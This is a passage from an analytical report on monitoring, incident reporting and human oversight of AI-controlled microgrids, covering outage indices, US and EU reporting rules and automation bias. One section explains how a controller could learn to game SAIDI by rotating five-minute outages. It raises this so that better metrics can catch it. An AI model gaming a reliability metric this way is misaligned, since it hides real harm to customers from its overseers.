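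Afterwards, in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC told FirstEnergy to write a procedure for notifying operators when a critical function fails. The British Columbia version of a later standard, WECC's *TOP-010-1*, goes further by requiring transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm software has failed. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives the example of a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence triggers a warning, and specifies that the monitor must not fail together with the alarm software.

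The standard doesn't apply to a town with 500 customers, but the town could copy it cheaply. A small device with its own battery and mobile connection could phone the operator if the heartbeat stops for five minutes. But a heartbeat may show only that a program is running, and FirstEnergy's frozen software might have passed that check after the restart. A daily test alarm is better. The device sends a test battery reading of 700 kWh to the alarm software but not to the controller, then checks that an alarm reaches the operator's phone.

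Sensors need similar checks. NERC suggests flagging data that are out of range, entered by hand or not updated in time. The battery reading that froze at 60% could pass all three checks if the sensor kept sending the same value with a new timestamp. The software should also look for values that should have changed but didn't. When the battery discharges at 300 kW, for example, its charge should fall by 1.25 percentage points every five minutes.

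Drift detectors can fail silently too. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a paper on forecasting demand for cloud computing, describes a detector that never triggered because it required the error to exceed its normal level by about 0.03, when the typical excess was about 0.005. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that research on drift detection rarely discusses how much the monitored quantity normally varies, which designers need to know to avoid this mistake. The town can test its CUSUM by replaying last winter's data with 40 kW added to the demand. The alarm should usually trigger within two or three weeks of replayed data.

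An availability target would not have revealed FirstEnergy's alarm failure. Dimeas and colleagues say control-centre technology must be available 99.95% of the year, which allows 4.4 hours of failure. FirstEnergy's alarms had been out for about two hours when the blackout spread, so they could still have met that target for 2003.

### Measuring outages

Utilities summarise the reliability of customers' supply in three indices. SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the number of minutes that the average customer goes without power in a year. SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, is the average number of interruptions per customer. CAIDI, the Customer Average Interruption Duration Index, is the average length of an interruption. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Distribution reliability measures guideline* (2024) defines CAIDI as equivalent to SAIDI divided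 by SAIFI. Indiana's large utilities report all three indices every year, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *2025 Reliability Report* (2026).

Suppose the example town has two outages in a year. One affects all 500 customers for 90 minutes, and the other affects 100 customers for 60 minutes:

SAIDI = (500 × 90 + 100 × 60) / 500 = 102 minutes

SAIFI = (500 + 100) / 500 = 1.2 interruptions

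CAIDI = 102 / 1.2 = 85 minutes

CAIDI can mislead when read on its own. If the town had prevented the smaller outage, SAIDI would have fallen to 90 minutes and SAIFI to 1.0, but CAIDI would have risen to 90 minutes. T&D World's *Understanding Distribution Reliability Metrics* warns that CAIDI can get worse while the other two indices improve.

Many published outage figures leave out major events such as hurricanes. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports that American customers lose power for about two hours a year excluding major events, which added nearly nine hours in 2024. Storms are a main reason for having a microgrid, so the town's regulator should ask for the indices both with and without major events. Outage totals can be high even when major events are excluded. The EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* reports an average of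 36 hours in 2025.

### How the indices can reward bad decisions

Under the American definition, an interruption counts towards these indices only if it lasts more than five minutes. The town's controller makes a decision every five minutes. On the winter evening when 300 kW had to go off, it could disconnect three of the seven switch groups for five minutes, then three others, and so on until a quarter to one. Each group would be without power for well over two hours in total, yet SAIDI would be zero. A controller could learn to do this in training, without anyone intending it, if the vendor used SAIDI in the reward.

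Shorter cut-offs would catch this trick. Electricity Canada's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)* uses one minute, and some European jurisdictions use one or three minutes. A simpler solution is to record every interruption, however short, and add up the time.

SAIDI also counts every customer equally. If the clinic draws 60 kW, disconnecting it affects one customer, while cutting the same load from homes at peak demand would affect about 37. A controller that minimised SAIDI would therefore cut off the clinic first. The operating envelope forbids that, but a breach would barely change SAIDI, so the regulator still needs a separate figure for minutes of lost supply to priority loads.

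### Leading indicators and pooled data

Even accurately reported outage figures are weak evidence of a controller's reliability in one small town. By the 3/n rule used earlier for simulated days, three years without a serious failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with about one failure a year. It would take 30 years without a serious failure to show that the rate is below one per decade, and the town will have replaced the controller long before then.

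Leading indicators are measurements that change before a failure happens. Useful ones for the town are the number of overrides, the smallest margin above the battery reserve, the forecast error and the results of generator tests. Test-starting the generator every week gives 52 results a year on the machine that failed in the stormy-night example. Suppose the decision module normally overrules the controller ten times a month. If overrides are independent, the probability of 20 or more in a month by chance is about 0.3%, so one month with 20 overrides is enough to justify an investigation.

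These indicators are useful only if they are connected to real failures. Overrides may also rise because the operator has tightened a limit, which makes the town safer. Few learning controllers are in service, so the link between more overrides and a higher risk of outages is largely an assumption. Records from many sites could test it.

Pooling data also gives better estimates of rare failures. Three years without a failure in 200 towns amount to 600 town-years, which puts the rate below about one failure per town in 200 years. But this holds only for failures that occur independently in each town. For a software flaw that would disable every town's microgrid on the same night, the record still covers only three years.

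Pooled data are especially useful after an update. Suppose overrides average four a month in the 100 towns on the old version and five in the 100 towns on the new one. In a single town, a difference of one override could easily be chance. Across all 200 similar towns, the difference in averages is more than three times its standard error, so the vendor should stop the release and find out why. The comparison requires every town to count overrides the same way. The town's five hours and twenty minutes under the fallback controller could count as one override, or as 64 if each decision is counted separately.

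Operators and vendors can game leading indicators as well. An operator can reduce overrides by loosening the limits, or run every generator test on a warm afternoon. The regulator should therefore read the number of overrides alongside the limits in force and ask for the temperature at each test. It should respond to a bad leading indicator with questions rather than fines, because fines would give operators a reason to hide early warnings.

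### Privacy, security and cost

Detailed electricity data can reveal how people live. Jhala and colleagues describe software that infers from a single meter which devices a household is using, and readings taken every five minutes may show when a family is away. For most decisions, the town's controller needs only the totals for its seven switch groups, each with about 70 customers. Individual readings can stay on site for billing, or for smart switches that limit power to single houses. The regulator can use the switching records alone to check whether outages rotate fairly. It also needs to know how many homes on the priority list have medical equipment, but not the residents' names.

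The vendor will probably want the town's data for retraining. CISA and its partners warn that operating data used for training may remain in the model in statistical form longer than it otherwise would, so the contract should specify which data the vendor may use and for what purpose. The agencies also recommend sending data out of the control network without giving outsiders permanent access to the network, so that attackers can't use a monitoring link to reach the breakers.

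On-site analysis helps with privacy and poor connections. Jhala and colleagues point out that remote microgrids can't count on online services and need smaller models that run locally. A site that calculates its own monthly summary has to send only a few hundred numbers, which even a slow satellite link can handle.

The equipment is a small part of the cost, and staff time is a larger one. If the watchdog device, a second meter and storage cost $3,000, and a mobile connection costs $600 a year, the town pays about $7 per customer in the first year and little more than $1 a year after that. A regulator that spends 15 minutes on each of 200 monthly summaries needs 50 hours of staff time a month. If software picks out the ten towns whose figures have changed most, and staff spend an hour on each of these and on five others chosen at random, the work takes 15 hours. The random checks may find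 problems that the software's ranking misses.

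## Which anomalies should be reported, to whom, and in what form?

A regulator can learn from a monthly summary that overrides have doubled in one town, but it needs reports on individual events to learn why. These events are anomalies, meaning departures from the expected behaviour of the equipment, data or controller, whether or not they cause harm. A near miss is an anomaly that could have caused an outage or damage but did not. Existing laws require reports of large outages, cyberattacks and serious harm, but not of most things that could go wrong with a learning controller in a small microgrid.

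### Reporting rules in the United States

American utilities report emergencies to the Department of Energy on Form DOE-417. The instructions, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, list 27 criteria, with deadlines that depend on the type of event:

| Deadline | Examples of events |
|---|---|
| One hour | Uncontrolled loss of 300 MW of load for more than 15 minutes, emergency shedding of 100 MW, collapse of a whole electrical system, a cyber event that interrupts operations |
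| Six hours | More than 50,000 customers without power for an hour |
| End of the next calendar day | An attempt to break into important grid control systems |
| 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | Loss of 200 MW for 15 minutes at a utility with a peak demand of up to 3,000 MW |

A final report is due within 72 hours of the incident. A utility that fails to file can face a civil penalty of up to $12,531 a day.

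NERC's *Event Reporting* standard (EOP-004-4) similarly requires companies on its register to report emergency load shedding of 100 MW or more, uncontrolled losses of 200 or 300 MW depending on the company's size, and the formation of any island of at least 100 MW. They have 24 hours or until the end of the next business day, whichever is later, and may send the DOE form instead of NERC's. On NERC's form, the company ticks a box for the type of event and may add a written description. NERC lists identifying trends among the possible uses of these reports, but a ticked box alone is little help in tracing a software fault.

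A third rule, CIP-008, covers cyber incidents. Texas RE defines a reportable incident as one that compromised or disrupted certain computer systems of the bulk-power grid or their electronic defences. Under version 6, now in force, a company must report such an incident within one hour and an attempt by the end of the next calendar day, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Incident Response and Incident Management* (2020), a newsletter from one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), FERC approved the next version in March 2026, and it takes effect in 2028. That version, NERC's *Cyber Security — Incident Reporting and Response Planning*, keeps the same deadlines. Companies must describe the effect on operations, the method of attack and how far the intruder got.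 Companies without high- or medium-impact systems are exempt.

### What the example town would have to report

Suppose the town's controller disconnects the same three neighbourhoods on 14 winter evenings, breaking the rotation rule. Each time it cuts 300 kW, which is 0.3% of the 100 MW reporting threshold for load shedding. Even losing the town's entire peak demand would be only 1/200 of the lowest threshold for uncontrolled loss of load. The town is not on NERC's register, and its 500 customers are far below the 50,000-customer threshold. The controller could therefore break the rule every winter without the town having to file a federal report. If 200 towns with the same controller each shed 500 kW at once, the total would reach 100 MW, but no single town would exceed the threshold.

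Several DOE criteria have no minimum size, and two of them could apply to the town even without an attack. One is the complete failure of a distribution system, which probably covers the stormy summer night when the whole town lost power. DOE tells small local utilities in Alaska and Hawaii to file under this criterion, so it evidently expects some reports from systems of this size. The other is islanding, when part of the grid keeps running in an otherwise blacked-out area. Read literally, this criterion would require the town to report within an hour that its microgrid had kept everyone supplied during a regional blackout. But the town would not have to report an evening when the controller wrongly cut off only the clinic.

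A report on the stormy night might not mention the controller either. The form's list of causes includes weather, generator failure, operator action and cyber events, which the department defines as disruptions caused by unauthorised access, but it doesn't include control software. The town would probably tick weather and generator failure, and the report would mention the emptied battery only if someone thought to describe it in the narrative. If an attacker had emptied the battery and caused an interruption, the town would have had to report a cyber event within an hour, however small the loss.

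Adding a box for control software would improve the form with little effort. The department has adapted the form to new technology before. The American Public Power Association reports that a recent update added a criterion for the loss of 500 MW from inverter-based sources, along with more detailed categories of cause.

### Reporting rules in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, to report serious incidents to a national authority. These are malfunctions or other incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or user becomes aware of the incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days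 for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that make electricity systems high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex postponed them. Vendors of microgrid controllers will therefore have almost nothing to report before then.

Many microgrid disruptions may not need a report under the EU AI Act. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a disruption counts as irreversible if, for example, it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available. An overnight blackout would not qualify. The Commission also considers that AI incidents in electricity need a report under the Act only if they breach fundamental rights, because operators already report disruptions under other EU laws. Its example is a load-shedding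 system that uses a proxy for household income and repeatedly cuts power to poor areas.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the article, which grants the exemption only where the provider is subject to equivalent reporting duties. In electricity, those duties usually fall on the operator rather than the vendor. If a high-risk controller cut off a clinic and a patient died as a result, the article would require a vendor without equivalent duties to report the death within ten days, but the draft guidance would not require a report. The guidance isn't binding, so a careful vendor should follow the article.

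The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause. The Commission counts software updates and changes to log files as possible alterations. A town that wants to roll back to the previous version after an outage should therefore first save a copy of the faulty version and its log.

Operators' main reporting duty comes from the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law. An operator covered by NIS2 must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption. Incidents include any event that compromises the availability of data or services on a computer network, even if no attacker is involved. NIS2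 therefore comes closer than the other regimes to covering controller faults and near misses. But it generally exempts small organisations, probably including the example town's operator.

### What a report should contain

An engineer could read every report filed under these rules without learning what a controller decided or why. A useful report needs at least nine fields:

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
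|---|---|---|
| Time | Start, end, time zone and whose clock | Allows comparison between sites |
| Operating mode | Connected, island or in transition | The same decision can be harmless in one mode and dangerous in another |
| Versions | Controller, decision module and operating envelope | Links a fault to an update or a changed limit |
| Observed and expected | Measured values beside the controller's predictions | Separates a bad forecast from a bad decision |
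| Limit approached | Which limit, and the smallest margin left | Indicates how close the event came to a breach |
| Fallback action | What runtime assurance blocked, and what the fallback controller did | Tests the safeguard as well as the controller |
| Human action | Who did what and when, including attempts that failed | Usually missing from the software's log |
| Effect on customers | Number affected, minutes without power, priority loads | Distinguishes harm from a near miss |
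| Suspected cause | Best current explanation and how certain it is | Gives other sites something to check |

Software can fill in most of the report from the decision log. A person has to add the human action and the suspected cause, and should be able to correct the cause later without erasing the first version. The mode, limit and cause fields need fixed lists of answers so that a regulator can sort thousands of reports, and a text box for anything the lists leave out.

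In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover details such as what happened, who was harmed, which sector was involved and what the AI system was doing. The European Commission wants EU reporting to align with the framework where possible. The OECD calls an event an AI incident if it causes harm and an AI hazard if it could cause harm, so a near miss at a microgrid would be a hazard.

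The OECD's framework has to suit hiring software and chatbots as well as power systems, so it has no standard fields for the operating mode, the margin to a physical limit or the response of a fallback controller. Without these, an engineer can't tell whether a safeguard worked or harm was avoided by chance. A microgrid report could use the OECD's criteria for the general description and add the power-system fields, so that the operator would only have to write one report.

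### Four levels of severity

No existing standard grades anomalies in AI-controlled microgrids. The scheme below takes its one-hour and 72-hour deadlines from DOE-417 and its 24-hour and one-month deadlines from NIS2. The definitions and the seven-day deadline are new.

| Level | What happened | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anomaly | Unusual behaviour that does not meet the tests below, such as a brief override or a drift alarm | Regulator, as a count in the monthly summary |
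| 2. Near miss | Runtime assurance or a person prevented a breach, and the intervention lasted over ten minutes, recurred within a week or had no known cause | Vendor within 24 hours, regulator within seven days |
| 3. Harm | The controller broke a limit, wrongly cut off customers or damaged equipment | Vendor and regulator within 24 hours, final report within a month |
| 4. Serious harm or common fault | The controller contributed to an injury or the loss of a priority load or the whole town, or the same fault appeared at several sites | Vendor and regulator by phone within an hour, written report within 72 hours, final report within a month |

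Load shedding that follows the operating envelope is not an anomaly, and it belongs in the outage statistics.

The extra conditions for level 2 keep the number of reports manageable. With ten overrides a month, reporting every one would mean 120 reports a year. At half an hour each, they would take 60 hours and cost the town $3,600 in staff time at $60 an hour. If one override in 20 meets the conditions, the town writes six reports a year, which take three hours and cost $180. An operator who is unsure of the level should choose the higher one and lower it later if necessary.

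### A near miss without an outage

Suppose the town's clocks go back an hour on 1 November, but the controller's clock doesn't. Solar forecasts arrive in standard time, so the controller now expects the sun an hour too early. For a week nobody notices, because the main grid makes up the difference. On 8 November, a planned line repair puts the town in island mode before dawn. The decision module checks the battery every minute, so it switches to the fallback controller when the charge falls to 817 kWh or below. The operator files this report:

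| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | 2, near miss |
| Time | 8 November, 06:41 to 06:53 standard time, from the decision module's clock |
| Operating mode | Island, for a planned line repair |
| Versions | Controller 3.3, decision module 1.5, operating envelope of 1 November |
| Expected | Demand 425 kW, diesel 200 kW, solar 225 kW, battery 0 kW |
| Observed | Demand 425 kW, diesel 200 kW, solar 0 kW, battery discharging at 225 kW |
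| Limit approached | Battery reserve of 800 kWh, lowest reading 815 kWh |
| Fallback action | Raised diesel to 600 kW and charged the battery at 175 kW, disconnected nothing |
| Human action | Operator answered the alarm at 06:44, found the controller's clock an hour fast and corrected it at 06:50 |
| Effect on customers | None |
| Suspected cause | Controller did not apply the clock change of 1 November, fairly certain |

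The fallback added 35 kWh to the battery in 12 minutes. That brought the charge to 850 kWh, enough for three more minutes at full discharge without drawing on the reserve, and the module returned control.

Without the module, the battery would have kept covering the shortfall until solar output reached the forecast level. If output had risen steadily to 225 kW over the next hour, the battery's charge would have fallen to about 700 kWh. A generator failure at that point would have left the clinic with three and a half hours of power instead of four.

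This event was too small to appear in any outage index. The report is still valuable because the expected and observed figures differ only in the solar output and the battery power that replaced it, which suggests the error was in the forecast rather than in the battery or its sensor. The reported time comes from the decision module because the controller's timestamps were wrong.

### Near misses or harm only

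A regulator that receives reports only of harm, such as outages, will learn more slowly than one that also receives reports of near misses. If each town has six reportable near misses a year and one controller-related outage every ten years, there are 60 near misses for each outage. Harm is easy to verify, though, and there is less of it to process. After a near miss, operators and regulators can argue at length about what would have happened without an override.

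Those 60 are useful only if near misses and outages have similar causes. Safety researchers have found that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes, so preventing small accidents may not prevent large ones. Many companies had concluded that it would after the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich published a ratio in 1931 of 300 harmless accidents to 29 minor injuries and one major injury. A regulator should therefore give most weight to near misses that could plausibly have ended in a blackout, such as a low battery reserve in island mode, rather than just try to reduce the total.

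Regulators of the bulk-power system have started to look at control behaviour as well as outages. NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2025* (2025) records the approval of standards on disturbance monitoring and on unexpected behaviour by inverter-based sources.

### What aviation shows about blame

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

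The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it was not a crime or an accident. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

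There is good evidence that this kind of protection produces more reports. After Denmark made reporting confidential and non-punitive in 2001, air traffic controllers' reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The number of such events is unlikely to have tripled, so most had probably gone unreported before. The evidence that reporting prevents accidents is weaker. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of reporting.

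In a microgrid, unlike a cockpit, software records every override, whether or not anyone admits to it. The regulator can therefore use the random log checks described earlier to confirm that the operator reported every near miss. This makes mandatory reporting of near misses enforceable and avoids the main weakness of voluntary schemes, where a rise in reports may only mean that people are more willing to report. But the log doesn't show that the operator slept through the first alarm or had loosened a limit to stop the alarms. The regulator relies on people to disclose such things honestly, so it should protect individuals who report their own mistakes.

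European aviation law has combined mandatory reporting with protection from blame since 2015. Crews and controllers must report listed events within 72 hours, and the law protects them except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Voluntary analysis can also follow a mandatory report. ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting* describes required reports to NERC and the DOE, after which the company is encouraged, but not obliged, to take part in a deeper analysis.

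The protection should cover people, not products. A vendor that learns of the clock fault from six towns and doesn't correct it should face a penalty, because otherwise filing reports would become a way to avoid fixing faults.

### Confidentiality and the burden on small operators

Reports are most useful when other operators can read them, but attackers can also learn from them. From the near-miss report above, an attacker could learn that a wrong clock can drain the town's reserve. The DOE treats most of the first part of its form, which gives the basic facts, as public and withholds the second part, which includes the narrative, as far as freedom-of-information law allows. A microgrid scheme could go further by sending the technical details promptly to every operator with the same controller and publishing them only after the vendor has corrected the fault.

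A town of 500 customers can be identified from the date and region of an outage, even if the public version omits the operator's name. Publishing quarterly figures for each vendor instead, such as near misses per 100 town-years, would protect the towns better and still help a council choose a controller. If reporting is voluntary, vendors could fairly object that these figures penalise those whose customers report conscientiously. The objection is much weaker if the regulator checks reports against the logs.

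For a small operator, duplicate forms may be a bigger burden than any single report. The DOE estimates that its form takes 1.8 hours on average. In the EU, one failure can trigger reporting duties under several laws. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes a Commission proposal for a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, where operators could meet several of these duties with one submission. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expects the proposal to have limited impact because it would not cover some of the parallel duties.

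Small operators also have few people available during an emergency. The DOE accepts a phone call first if the utility is busy restoring power, and a town with one engineer on duty needs the same option. The vendor could prepare the written report from the log for the engineer to check, but the engineer should be able to send it without the vendor's approval.

### Finding a fault common to many sites

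With six near misses per town each year, a regulator of 200 towns receives about 23 reports a week. Suppose a storm in the second week of November puts many of the towns in island mode, and the clock fault causes 12 extra near misses, bringing the week's total to 35. That total is not alarming in itself, since chance alone would produce 35 or more reports in a week about once every 20 months.

The fields in each report help the regulator see patterns across towns. Suppose it normally gets one report a week of solar output far below forecast between six and eight in the morning. This week it gets 13, and 12 of them come from towns running software version 3.3, which half of the towns use. If the version made no difference, the chance of 12 or more coming from those towns would be less than 1 in 500. The regulator should still check whether a storm hit more of the towns with the newer version.

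The next step is to ask the vendor to run versions 3.2 and 3.3 on the logged inputs from the 12 towns. If only 3.3 mishandles the clock change, the regulator can treat the fault as level 4 and warn all 100 towns that run it. The 88 that reported nothing may have the same wrong clock and not have noticed yet, because the main grid makes up for the error.

This works only if the reports are collected in one place. If 20 state regulators each supervised ten of the towns, most would receive one of the 12 reports or none. A regulator that received one would see only a minor clock error that the operator had already corrected. The regulators would need a shared database with the same fields and definitions. A national laboratory could run it, as NASA runs one for aviation, so that operators would not be reporting their mistakes directly to the body that can fine them.

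## When should people intervene, and can they do so in time?

A regulator that warns 100 towns about a faulty clock needs somebody in each town who can act on the warning. Whether that person can help depends mainly on how fast the problem develops. If a clock is wrong in connected mode, they have days to respond. But in South Australia in September 2016, the whole state lost power about 90 seconds after a storm damaged a power line.

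| Time available | Example | What responds | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Short circuit | Protection relays | Choose the settings beforehand, study the recordings afterwards |
| Seconds | Main grid fails | Droop control, automatic switch to the fallback controller | Review the event the same day |
| Minutes to hours | Battery nearing its reserve, generator won't start | Operator | Override the controller, send a crew, decide who loses power |
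| Days to months | Same fault in several towns | Regulator and vendor | Change the limits or withdraw a version |

An intervention takes longer than the decision itself. Suppose the example town's on-call engineer needs three minutes to answer the phone, five to log in and read the situation, and three to decide and send a command. If the command is to start the diesel generator, it takes another ten minutes to reach full power. The total time T is 21 minutes. To finish before the battery falls to its 800 kWh reserve, the engineer must get the alarm while the battery still holds

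800 kWh + P × T

where P is the power the battery is delivering. That comes to 905 kWh at 300 kW and 1,150 kWh at 1,000 kW. An alarm at a fixed 1,000 kWh would leave 40 minutes at 300 kW but only 12 at 1,000 kW, so the alarm should depend on the time left and not on the charge.

Runtime assurance should protect the reserve even if nobody responds. The engineer handles questions the fallback controller can't resolve, such as how long the outage will last or whether the clinic can move a patient.

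### Three levels of involvement

A person can be required to approve each action before it reaches the equipment, which engineers often call "human in the loop". Under supervision by exception, often called "human on the loop", the controller acts on its own and software calls a person when something unusual happens. People can also set goals and review results, choosing the limits and the reward in advance and checking the records later.

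The town needs all three. A person should approve the few actions that the envelope reserves for people, such as re-energising a line after a fault. The engineer can supervise the rest by exception, and the council and the regulator can review the limits once a year. Supervision by exception covers only the problems that somebody thought to define as exceptions. On the stormy summer night, no alarm would have sounded while the controller emptied the battery unless somebody had already set one for a low reserve.

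*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight by who carries it out. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers look for patterns and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officials enforce laws and contracts. One person can hold several of these roles, which is likely in a town with one engineer. The regulator then has more reason to check the logs itself, because the engineer may be the only other person who reads them.

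### Who should have the final say?

Official and academic advice differs on how much an AI system may do without a person's approval. NERC wants operators to have the final say when AI is used in the real-time operation of the bulk-power system, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a 2024 NERC white paper. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of recommendations that help operators make faster and better-informed decisions.

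CISA and its partner agencies allow AI to act directly, with the cautions described earlier. They hold people ultimately responsible for safety and strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, leave room for more autonomy. Their framework covers power grids, railways and air traffic, and has three modes:

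- AI-assisted human control, in which the software gathers information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries them out.
- Joint decision-making, in which the person and the AI can each act independently, so each needs to know what the other is doing.
- Full AI control, in which a person combines simple automatic functions to accomplish a task and ideally never has to intervene in them. If a fault occurs, the system must be able to return to a lower level of automation, where people can control it in detail.

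The power-grid example in the same paper is much more cautious. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a transmission control room, proposes ways to prevent line overloads over the next 24 hours, and operators decide what to do. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want evidence that the tool is reliable, robust and explainable before anyone explores a more autonomous mode.

Jhala and colleagues are the most ambitious about AI in microgrids. They expect it to manage a microgrid autonomously during disturbances, because complex disturbances can develop in ways that are hard for people to predict or for fixed rules to handle. But they also call for fallback mechanisms and for operators who can override the AI.

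Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the systems. NERC and ERCOT deal with large grids that have staffed control rooms, where a wrong action could affect millions of people. GridOptions has hours to plan. A town of 500 customers has no control room and only seconds to respond when the main grid fails. Even on the bulk-power system, relays and emergency load shedding act without human approval, so people can sensibly have "the final say" only on decisions that leave them time to intervene.

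Sources disagree on whether a person should approve each action of a microgrid scheduler that acts every five minutes. CISA's advice to limit active control without a person in the loop suggests requiring approval, while Jhala and colleagues would let the controller act. For the example town, approval isn't workable at night, because the engineer needs 11 minutes to respond and the proposed action is out of date after five. Supervision by exception within an operating envelope is a reasonable compromise, but only if the fallback works and the engineer can take over.

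### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

There is little direct evidence from power-system control rooms. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment in which a neural network recommended ways to prevent overloads on a simulated grid. In the pilot, a single participant used one console representing the live system and another for trying out solutions, then carried out a solution and completed a survey. Findings from one person may help improve the tool, but they can't show how often operators accept bad advice.

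Better evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, comes from other fields. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor gauges during a simulated flight. When a computer aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

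Automation bias seems to depend a great deal on how much people have at stake, and students in a laboratory have little. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for oversight by a town engineer, whose neighbours lose power after a mistake. However, most of the studies that found bias involved predictions, which are harder to check, and a microgrid schedule depends largely on predictions.

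*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how well people take over when automation fails. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task with more or less automated help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation missed a conflict and participants had to resolve it themselves, those with less automation did so faster. This fits a common theory that more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at handling failures.

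The theory may not hold for experienced crews. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested it with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, because they considered the existing evidence weak for complex work. They did not find the predicted trade-off. But a licensed crew already in the control room is a poor guide to how one engineer will perform when an alarm wakes them at night, so for the example town it is safer to assume that takeover will be slow.

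How software presents its advice may also help. GridOptions gives operators several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust, but they report no measurements of either.

Asking people to check everything is a poor alternative. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and did not involve electricity, but someone reviewing 288 battery settings a day would face much the same problem.

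### An engineer on call at two in the morning

Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Oversight is effective only if the overseer has the power to act, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks, self-control, and the right intentions. Suppose the example town is remote, has no main grid within reach, and relies on one engineer, who is asleep at home when an alarm sounds at 2 a.m. in January.

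To intervene, the engineer needs a remote connection that works in a blackout, a physical switch at the site in case that connection fails, and authority to disconnect homes without first calling the mayor. A broken generator can't be repaired remotely, so the reserve has to last until the engineer arrives. If a closed road can delay the engineer for eight hours, a four-hour reserve is too small, and the priority loads need 1,600 kWh to cover the delay.

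The engineer's knowledge depends partly on the alarm. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A message that reads "battery low" isn't enough, because the engineer can't tell from it whether the problem can wait until morning. The engineer also has to know the controller's weaknesses, such as unreliable demand forecasts below −20 °C.

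Self-control means being fit to act, which rules out being drunk or exhausted. Nobody can meet this condition every night of the year. Ten towns could share a rota, so that each engineer is on call one night in ten. This works well on an ordinary night, but a regional storm might trigger alarms in all ten towns at once. At 11 minutes per town, the last would wait 99 minutes before the engineer looked at it. The rota should put extra engineers on call whenever the weather service issues a storm warning.

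The engineer probably has good intentions, but the council can undermine them. If it blames the engineer for any outage that follows an override, and the vendor for any outage that follows inaction, the engineer has a reason to leave a bad decision alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. If the town can't meet all four conditions on a January night, its safety plan should rely on the fallback controller and a larger reserve instead of the engineer.

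### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act turns parts of this test into law for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each decision of a microgrid controller, so supervision by exception can comply.

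Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that awareness is enough and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly.

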